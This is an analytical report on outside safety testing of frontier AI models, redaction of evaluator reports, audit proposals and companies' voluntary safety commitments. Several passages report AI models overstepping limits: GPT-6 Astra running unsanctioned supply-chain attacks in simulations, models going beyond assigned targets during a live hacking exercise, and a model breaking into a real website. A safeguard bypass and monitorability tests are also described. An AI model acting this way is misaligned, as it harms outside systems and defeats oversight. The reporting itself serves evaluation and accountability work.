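The developer usually reads the tester's draft. It can correct mistakes and remove trade secrets or details that would help an attacker, but it may also be tempted to remove anything embarrassing. In the 2026 pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public version, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated in the public version that nothing the companies had redacted was important to its conclusions, except where it said otherwise.

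A reader can't tell a complete report from a heavily cut one without a statement of this kind, and the tester can judge a cut only if it has seen the original. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted draft of its report. After an earlier METR evaluation of an OpenAI model, Sato, who works at METR, listed what OpenAI's review had removed, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning. He said the cuts didn't affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a document "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact", a caution that readers of these reports can easily miss.

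Publication comes last, and its timing affects who can use the results. METR published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, the day OpenAI opened the model's limited preview, so most customers could read it before they had access. A report published a month after launch can still inform the public and the next round of safeguards, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to adopt the model on the first day.

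### How the CAISI and UK AISI agreements developed

Between October 2023 and February 2024, UK AISI started testing models before their release. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to run joint tests and share access to models. The American institute, now CAISI, announced its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that August, according to MeriTalk. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published their findings in November and December.

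The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their terms. By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated both to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan, and had signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements allow tests in classified settings and let experts from other parts of the government take part. Meta is not among the five developers in these announcements, though it took part in METR's pilot. UK AISI expanded its work with Google DeepMind in December 2025 under a research memorandum, and announced a partnership with Microsoft on the same day in May as CAISI did.

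UK AISI publishes separate evaluations of some well-known models, including Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. CAISI's May announcement gave the number of its evaluations but none of their results. Secrecy is easier to justify for tests of national-security risks, but the public then can't judge how thorough the tests were or whether developers acted on the results.

The documented effects of outside testing are mostly fixes to flaws that testers found. In 2025 CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could, in certain conditions, have let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in the biological-misuse safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, which also led to fixes. For that work OpenAI had shared its safety monitor's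 reasoning and supplied versions without the usual refusals, and this deeper access seems to have helped. OpenAI credits these voluntary collaborations with "real-world security improvements".

Test results that delayed a launch are harder to find. The clearest delay came in the summer of 2026, when GPT-5.6 stayed in a limited preview while CAISI ran extra tests, but OpenAI had limited the release because the White House asked it to. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so finding one can't by itself be a reason to hold back a model. Under these agreements, the developer decides which vulnerabilities are serious enough to do so.

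### What UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's spring 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.5 led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards, but the public got no outside confirmation that the changes worked. The model was among the strongest the institute had tested on hacking tasks and the second to complete one of its simulated multi-step attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. In about six hours, testers also found a way to bypass the safeguards on every malicious request they had prepared. After OpenAI changed the safeguards, a configuration problem kept UK AISI from completing its check of the final version, DigitalToday reports.

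Later in the year, the institute tested what GPT-6 Astra does without being asked. In several real incidents over the summer, models given a security exercise had attacked systems outside it, and UK AISI wanted to know before Astra's release whether Astra would do the same. In simulation, Astra carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that others rely on) in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) adds that Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

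No real system came to harm. To see what the model would attempt, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often customers would see an attack. It also depends on the scenarios the testers chose. The comparison with the two earlier models is probably more informative, because it suggests that OpenAI's newer model needed its filters more.

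OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that UK AISI had tested it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a section on UK AISI's alignment tests and another on its tests of monitorability, meaning how well people can spot misbehaviour by following a model's reasoning. UK AISI published its own report on 28 September, so early users probably had only OpenAI's summary to go on.

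Testers can also cause incidents. During a UK AISI hacking exercise in July 2026, models with live internet access went beyond their assigned targets 19 times. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two of these events involved GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI detected the activity after three days and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI only six days later. In a separate test by the security company Irregular, a configuration error left an OpenAI model connected to the internet, and the model broke into a real website.

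OpenAI then promised to review how it agrees on the scope of outside tests, how it handles requests for lower safeguards or internet access, and when a test must stop. This was a sensible response to two accidents, but it could also give developers more control over the tests most likely to produce an awkward result, unless someone else helps set the rules.

### METR spends eleven weeks at Anthropic

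METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows how far an invited review can go. Anthropic let METR examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research, which could let each model help build its successor sooner. Anthropic invited the review while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

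The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (units of model use), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The access Anthropic gave METR, which METR called "unprecedented", included figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores of internal models, and the company's own forecasts and estimates of the speed-up.

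Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. METR could question the researchers about a benchmark score but could not run the benchmark on the model. However, it kept sole control over its methods and conclusions.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty.

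The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Its scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A figure of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything has changed, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic now makes nearly three years of its earlier progress in one year.

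Interviews and surveys didn't narrow this range much. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, because a researcher who writes code much faster may still have to wait for a training run. This is a good reason to give testers company data as well as access to staff.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any finding depended heavily on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where the gaps are but have to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be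 ideal".

Anthropic said it had removed information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The concern is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could add to the risk METR was studying. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost anything it wants to hide from competitors or investors, and the public can't tell safety redactions from commercial ones. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggests that Congress subpoena the rest.

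METR's access was most clearly useful when it compared the public and confidential versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which differed in a way that no test of Anthropic's public models could have revealed. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. In the confidential version, Brinsa reports, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the confidential version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

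The comparison mattered because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI-driven research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the threshold.

METR had publicly disagreed with Anthropic before. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticised the staff survey behind it. Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, so in this case, at least, public criticism did not lead a developer to restrict an evaluator's access.

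### What a proper audit would require

Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, and other developers don't have to do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, proposes making this kind of access routine, with common standards. Auditors would measure a developer against its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. It would also cover models that only the company's own staff use.

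The paper proposes four levels of assurance. It describes the first, in which auditors mostly assess a particular system, as the peak of current practice and recommends it as the minimum for all frontier AI. The second, a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, gives auditors more non-public information and has them examine risks across the whole company. Only the fourth, which is not yet achievable, would let auditors rule out deception.

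METR's work at Anthropic has some features of the second level, since METR saw company-wide data and talked to staff. But the work covered only one question, and a company that can decline requests can still withhold a damaging document. No outside tester, including METR, could have ruled out deception under such terms.

To protect auditors' independence, the proposal would require them to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. People moving between an auditor and a developer, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. Auditors would choose their own measures, and companies could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. The rules would also apply to some of the paper's contributors, who work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess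 AI.

METR can afford to meet part of this standard. It raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which is mostly enough to keep a non-profit of its size from depending on any one developer's fees. But METR also lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as suppliers of access and tokens, and without them it could not study unreleased models at all. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they assess. Rules on shareholdings or fees cannot remove the dependence on access, which is a reason for a law that guarantees access.

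The proposal would protect secrets mainly by limiting who sees them. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive files on the developer's premises, under a strict confidentiality agreement, and share only their conclusions with colleagues. If material were too sensitive for that, an AI system could read it and give auditors a summary, but the auditors would need to know that nobody had set up the system to leave things out.

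Developers do have grounds for caution about outsiders' security, because an evaluator that holds secrets from several of them is an attractive target. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information.

The audit that the Accord calls for leaves most of these points open. The table compares it with the proposal and with METR's assessment.

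| | Brundage and colleagues' proposal | METR at Anthropic | The Accord's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The company's safety and security practices as a whole | How much AI is speeding up research | Whether the company's controls work |
| Access | Deep enough for the audit's scope | Internal data and staff, but Anthropic could decline requests | Left to the company and the auditor |
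| Independence | Financial disclosure, standard terms and waiting periods | No payment, but free tokens | Required, but without detailed rules |
| Who chooses the methods | The auditor | METR | Left to the company and the auditor |
| What the public sees | A summary or redacted report | Conclusions and some of the evidence | No publication required |

A signatory of the Accord could still choose to meet the higher standard. Anthropic describes its arrangement with METR as "employee-like access" and says that METR will publish its risk assessments. It is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Another company could hire an auditor for a short document review, keep the report private and satisfy the Accord just as well.

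Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, doubts that audits can do much yet. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that talk of verification is premature. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but AI companies rarely make claims about loss of control that anyone could clearly prove or disprove. A model may do well on behavioural tests only because training taught it to pass them. She wants companies to publish more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out what a good standard would be.

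Her objection is strongest for predictions about future models. An auditor can already check simpler claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised, whether a filter was on at launch, or whether a public report matches the private one. To check even these, the auditor needs to know what the company has promised. Under the Accord's timetable, the companies are to hire auditors by 31 December but have until the end of January to set minimum standards for the controls the auditors will assess.

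## Have the companies kept their voluntary commitments?

An auditor can check whether a developer kept a promise only if the promise was clear. Besides the Accord, leading developers have made three sets of safety promises to governments: at the White House in July 2023, for a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and in Paris in November 2026. On the public evidence, the largest developers have kept most of the promises they could meet by publishing a document or joining a forum. But by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened their promise to stop if a model became too dangerous, which could cost them more than any other promise.

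### The White House promises of 2023

Seven companies, including these four, made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The table paraphrases the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

| Promise | How precise it is | What outsiders can check |
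|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, including with independent experts | Names the risks to cover, but no amount of testing | Whether the company reports tests, but hardly how good they were |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | "Work toward" sharing, and join a forum | Membership of the forum, but not what members tell one another |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Limit access and watch for insider threats | Very little, since details could help a thief |
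| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Offer prizes, or add AI to an existing reward scheme | Whether a scheme exists and what it covers |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | Use watermarks, records of origin, or both | Whether the marks are there and survive editing |
| Publish reports on what models can do, their limits and their safety tests | One for each significant new model, with no deadline | Whether and when the report appears |
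| Prioritise research on harms to society | Names bias, discrimination and privacy, but no amount of research | Only that some research exists |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | No amount or target | Only that some projects exist |

Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already released. A company could release a model slightly weaker than the best on the market without having to report on it. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), an Associated Press report, noted that some commitments called for outside oversight without naming who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

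The companies intended the promises to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Trump's repeal of the Biden order did not cancel them. But European and Californian laws now cover some of the same issues, so a signatory could argue that parts of its 2023 pledge have expired.

### Seoul adds a deadline and a stopping rule

Sixteen organisations signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has the full text in its entry *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

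The signatories promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check in the three texts because it calls for a specific document by a specific date.

The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. This promise could hurt a developer's business more than any other in the three texts. However, each company sets its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed one.

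The last commitment, on outside involvement, is much weaker than it sounds. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others help assess their models, so a company that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so.

### The Paris Call

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

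Governments' copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and notes that others could join. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, lists nine countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan, but only nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. Both the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) name verification among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian copy leaves the word out.

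Developers that signed promised to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks. They also promised to support independent evaluation, but qualified this twice in one sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate". They promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed in 2024, would have required a similar ability. Outsiders can't tell whether a shutdown mechanism exists or works without access to the company's systems.

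All signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Outsiders will be able to check this once somebody has designed the format, but the text sets no date. The signatories also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. In Europe the law already requires much of this, and where an authority has set no standards, the promise commits them to little. Less than a month after the signing, it was too early to judge whether anyone had kept the Paris promises.

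### How 16 companies scored on the 2023 promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of those commitments, covering what companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. It splits the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording. Each of the 16 signatories scored one point for every indicator that its own publications showed it had met, and zero otherwise. For "empowering trust and safety teams", for example, the company had to identify such a team and show that it had adequate resources or the authority to act.

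Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and the whole group discussed the rest. Disagreement on nearly one score in four suggests that the promises remained vague even after the researchers had broken them down.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of 30 points (83%), and Apple came last with four (13%), but it had signed a year after the first group. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety.

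| Promise | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reports | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 64% |
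| Research on societal risks | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| **All 30 indicators** | **83%** | **80%** | **77%** | **67%** | **53%** |

The results on outside checking are weaker than the headline scores. Only eight of the 16 companies had published enough to show that outsiders red-teamed their models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with a government, because of their agreements with the US testing institute now called CAISI. Google and Microsoft would presumably get that point today, since both signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026.

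Security of model weights had the lowest average score, which the paper gives as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The figures differ because the text lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among eleven companies that scored zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks. Meta may have scored zero partly because it published the weights of its main models in 2024 for anyone to download. But the commitment was about weights before release, when a thief could still get something the public didn't have.

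The 34% average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws is probably too low. The White House text let companies either set up a new reward scheme or add AI to an existing one, but the study gave one point for each. Google and Meta had added AI to existing schemes, so they received half marks for what looks like a kept promise. If either option counts in full, the average rises to 50%, because eight of the 16 companies had done at least one. The other eight had apparently done neither, since a reward scheme works only if people know about it and the companies had no obvious reason to hide one.

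### What public evidence leaves out

The study gives companies no credit for work they don't disclose, although they had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments. A company that keeps its excellent security measures secret scores zero for them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that secrecy can be reasonable for security. The bias should be smallest for public reports, since a company that doesn't publish one has broken its promise. Even there, Google and Meta didn't earn the point for publishing the results of adversarial testing.

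Other choices made the scores too generous. A company that produced no images or sound got full marks for labelling them. Anthropic, whose models then wrote only text, received four of its 24 points this way. Without those indicators, it would have scored 20 out of 26, or 77%. The researchers also gave credit for a constructive step even when the company did something else that worked against the same goal. Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

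Companies also earn points for taking an action regardless of how well they do it, so a week of superficial red-teaming could count as much as six months of careful work. The scores can't show that the pledge changed any company's behaviour, either. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined two months later averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months between signing and scoring. The researchers suspect that the promises better fitted the first group's existing business.

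In July 2024, MIT Technology Review had asked the seven original signatories about their progress, and six replied. Its findings were broadly similar, with the most progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, and less on sharing information, helping outsiders report flaws and publishing reports.

### What the AI Safety Index found in 2026

In the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic got a C+ (2.66), OpenAI a C (2.28), Google DeepMind a C (2.01) and Meta a D+ (1.32). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

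These grades reflect the experts' opinion of a company's practices, so a C does not mean that the company broke half of its promises. The experts could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of them share the institute's strong concerns about AI risk. Like the earlier study, the index depends mostly on what companies choose to publish, which its compilers could not independently verify.

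The index does help in checking the simplest Seoul promise, which was to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published one by June 2026. Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) had not, so they clearly broke the commitment they had signed in Seoul.

Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, because their customers decide how to adapt a model and can add their own controls. It also objected to a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. Both objections are about how to grade safety. Neither is a reason a company could not publish the framework it had promised, and Meta has published one despite releasing open-weight models.

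The index suggests that what companies did publish often falls short of the Seoul text. The signatories had agreed that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Reviewers found that the thresholds are rarely quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. Companies had also promised to assign clear responsibilities. But reviewers could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind can halt a release independently of its executives, and OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group.

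Some testing also comes late. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing a model only after its staff had been using it widely for some time. No other company explained how external tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

### Late reports and slow access

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, to the public on 25 March 2025. It did not publish a model card, which describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April, 22 days later. A fuller technical report followed on 28 April. Google said that the March version was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model was generally available.

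That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through rigorous safety checks by UK AISI and other outside testers.

Google has a reasonable argument based on the wording, since neither the White House commitment nor the Seoul one sets a deadline for reporting on a particular model. But neither makes an exception for experimental releases. The public could use this model from the first day, and people who wanted to read about its risks first had to wait three weeks. If calling a model experimental can postpone the report, a company can release any model first and document it whenever it likes.

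Governments have had to wait for access too. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the new British institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute this access. When asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the British government said the new agreements in Seoul "speak for themselves". Later that year, the institute did get access to several models before release, so the developers involved seem to have kept their promise late.

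Even a promise with a number in it can be hard to check. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had already secured for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team responsible for that research in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Altman agreed that there was a lot more to do and said OpenAI was committed to doing it. The pledge had no yearly schedule, and no outsider could see how much computing power the team got. OpenAI could in theory still meet the pledge by July 2027.

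California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns a more serious promise, to keep strict control over experimental models. If the case goes to trial, a judge may see internal records that neither the index nor the academic study could use.

### When the company rewrites the promise

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it first. OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

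The reasoning is plausible. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, OpenAI protects few people by refusing to release a similar one. The clause is also easier to monitor than most of the promises in this section, because OpenAI must announce any adjustment.

This lets the least careful developer set the standard. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 9 out of 10, and a competitor releases an equally capable model whose safeguards rate 3. OpenAI could cut its own to 4 and still be the more careful of the two. That cut would also give attackers a second dangerous model to try, and perhaps a better one. OpenAI itself decides whether the extra risk is meaningful.

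Anthropic went further in February 2026 with the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 version committed the company to pause training if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time. According to one reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, the new version replaces a pause that Anthropic would make alone with a mere "consideration" of one that depends on competitors. The reviewer thinks this retreat has "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

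Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is the same problem as in the earlier two-developer example, where the company that tests alone gets the worst result. But Anthropic knew about competition when it made the promise in 2023, and the promise was valuable because it did not depend on what other developers did. The revised framework promises less, but it also makes Anthropic easier to check. The index credits it with outside reviews of the company's risk reports and of its compliance with its own procedures.

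Reviewers also concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments. All four companies had signed the Seoul text, which contains no exception for competition. It lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why. It seems a stretch to argue that this covers the new clauses, because the flexibility applies to how a company meets the commitments, and a developer that goes ahead with a model above its own threshold has not met them.

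The changes weaken the companies' future commitments, but there is no public evidence that any of the four has yet released a model that the old wording would have required it to withhold. Reviewers called the changes "moving goalposts", according to Axios. California's SB 53 does not restore the old promises, because it holds developers only to their current frameworks.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause. According to the index, each call would apply only if several well-funded developers, in China as well as the United States, stopped at the same time on terms that others could verify. None of them offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger or end a pause.

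### Models and contracts the companies gave up

Anthropic's decision to limit Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners is the best evidence that a developer will accept some cost without a law requiring it. Its researchers reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown security flaws in nearly every major operating system and web browser. The model could write working attacks without human guidance, in some cases for less than $50 a run.

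It is hard to say how much this cost Anthropic. It had no general sales from its new generation of models until it released Fable 5 about two months later, and competitors catch up quickly. But the partners were valuable customers, and the publicity advertised the model's capabilities. The limited release also came only weeks after Anthropic had loosened its pause commitment. A developer can evidently show restraint it has not promised, which is good for safety, but outsiders cannot rely on it to do so again with the next model.

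OpenAI's clearest case of voluntary restraint is a smaller one. In July 2025, a few days before the planned launch of the company's first open-weight language model in years, Altman postponed it to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He explained that nobody can take weights back once they are out. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, about three weeks late. Its limited launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 is weaker evidence, because the White House had asked for the limits.

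The public record probably misses some restraint, since outsiders rarely hear about a model that a company quietly decides not to release. But companies have an obvious reason to publicise such decisions, so there are probably few large sacrifices that nobody knows about.

Anthropic also lost a contract rather than drop a limit on how customers may use its models. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance inside the United States. This limit was narrower than Anthropic's original one, since Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all abandoned earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

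Keeping such a limit is harder once a customer has the model. When interviewers asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the system had been used, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

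## Can voluntary testing take the place of regulation?

Voluntary testing could replace regulation by doing the same job well enough to make a law unnecessary. It could also replace regulation politically, by convincing legislators that a law is unnecessary, even if the testing is poor. Testers' results help to show whether voluntary testing does the job. Most of the evidence on its political effect comes from older industries, especially chemicals.

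### The parts of a regulator's job that invited testers do

A regulator with full powers would do five things for frontier models. The table compares these with what CAISI, UK AISI and METR provide when a developer invites them in.

| What a regulator does | What invited testing supplies | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Obtains information | Test results, and sometimes internal data | The right to demand what a developer would rather withhold |
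| Sets a standard | Tests, methods and advice | A pass mark that binds the developer |
| Stops a release | Reasons for the developer to wait | Any power to make it wait |
| Punishes | Bad publicity, if the tester may publish | Fines, orders and bans |
| Covers companies that would not volunteer | Tests of open-weight models once anyone can download them | Access to closed models, and to any model before release |

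Voluntary testing is most useful for obtaining information, although developers control how much time and access testers get and much of what the public sees. It also gets flaws fixed when the fix is easy and the developer already wants it. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and the threat of a fine is unlikely to have made it act faster. But if a fix takes four weeks and the launch is in ten days, the developer may want to launch before the fix is ready, and the tester can only advise against it.

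A private body could write standards without any legal power, and events in the summer of 2026 showed the need for them. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* reports that when officials worried about a bypass of Anthropic's safeguards in June, the industry and the government had no shared view of how severe a bypass must be to cause concern. One source thought an agreed severity scale might have prevented the export controls on Fable 5. Testers and developers could write such a scale without waiting for Congress, but getting a developer to hold back a model that scored badly on it would be much harder.

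The biggest gap in voluntary testing is coverage. Meta is not among the five developers whose agreements CAISI has announced. Moonshot, a Chinese developer whose Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, has little reason to invite an American government tester. A law could reach such a company when it sells in the United States, as Hassabis's plan would. But Kahn (2026) points out in *A FINRA for AI?* that even mandatory tests for the American market would miss a model that a foreign government builds for its own military.

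A regulator with legal powers may not use them. The EU AI Office has powers of all five kinds, but by early December 2026 it had announced no formal proceedings or fines against a developer of general-purpose models. Voluntary testing should therefore be compared with the regulator that a legislature would actually create and fund. Axios reports that CAISI has an operating budget of $15 million and that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates it needs $84 million a year for its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan. If Congress gave CAISI a veto but didn't change its budget, developers would probably face long queues or superficial tests.

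### How a voluntary programme can head off a law

Companies sometimes restrain themselves to avoid being regulated. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model of this idea. In the model, getting a law passed is costly for the public because people have to organise and put pressure on politicians. If a campaign would cost them 30 and the law would bring them benefits worth 100, they will campaign. But if companies voluntarily provide 75 of the 100, a law would add only 25, which is less than the cost of the campaign, so people won't campaign.

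The model borrows from theories of how a company keeps competitors out of its market, usually by making entry less profitable for them. In this model, the company keeps the public out of politics by making people better off. Maxwell and colleagues also found evidence for the theory in data on toxic chemicals. As membership of conservation groups grew, which they took as a sign that regulation was becoming more likely, firms cut their toxic releases.

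In this model, people stop campaigning for a law only if the voluntary measures leave them at least as well off as campaigning would. Forestalling the law therefore doesn't harm them, provided they know what the measures are worth. People mostly don't know what voluntary AI testing is worth, because they can't see the terms or the full results.

One risk of voluntary testing is that a company can benefit from it just because it makes a law less likely, even if the testers never find a flaw. In an invented example, a law would cost a company 100 and has a 50% chance of passing, so the company expects to pay 0.5 × 100 = 50. A voluntary testing programme costs 20 and cuts the chance of a law to 20%. The company now expects to pay 20 + (0.2 × 100) = 40, which saves it 10 on average.

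Suppose the law is worth 200 to the public and would replace the programme. Without the programme, the public can expect 0.5 × 200 = 100. With a programme worth V, the public has a 20% chance of getting the law and an 80% chance of keeping the programme:

(0.2 × 200) + (0.8 × V) = 40 + 0.8V

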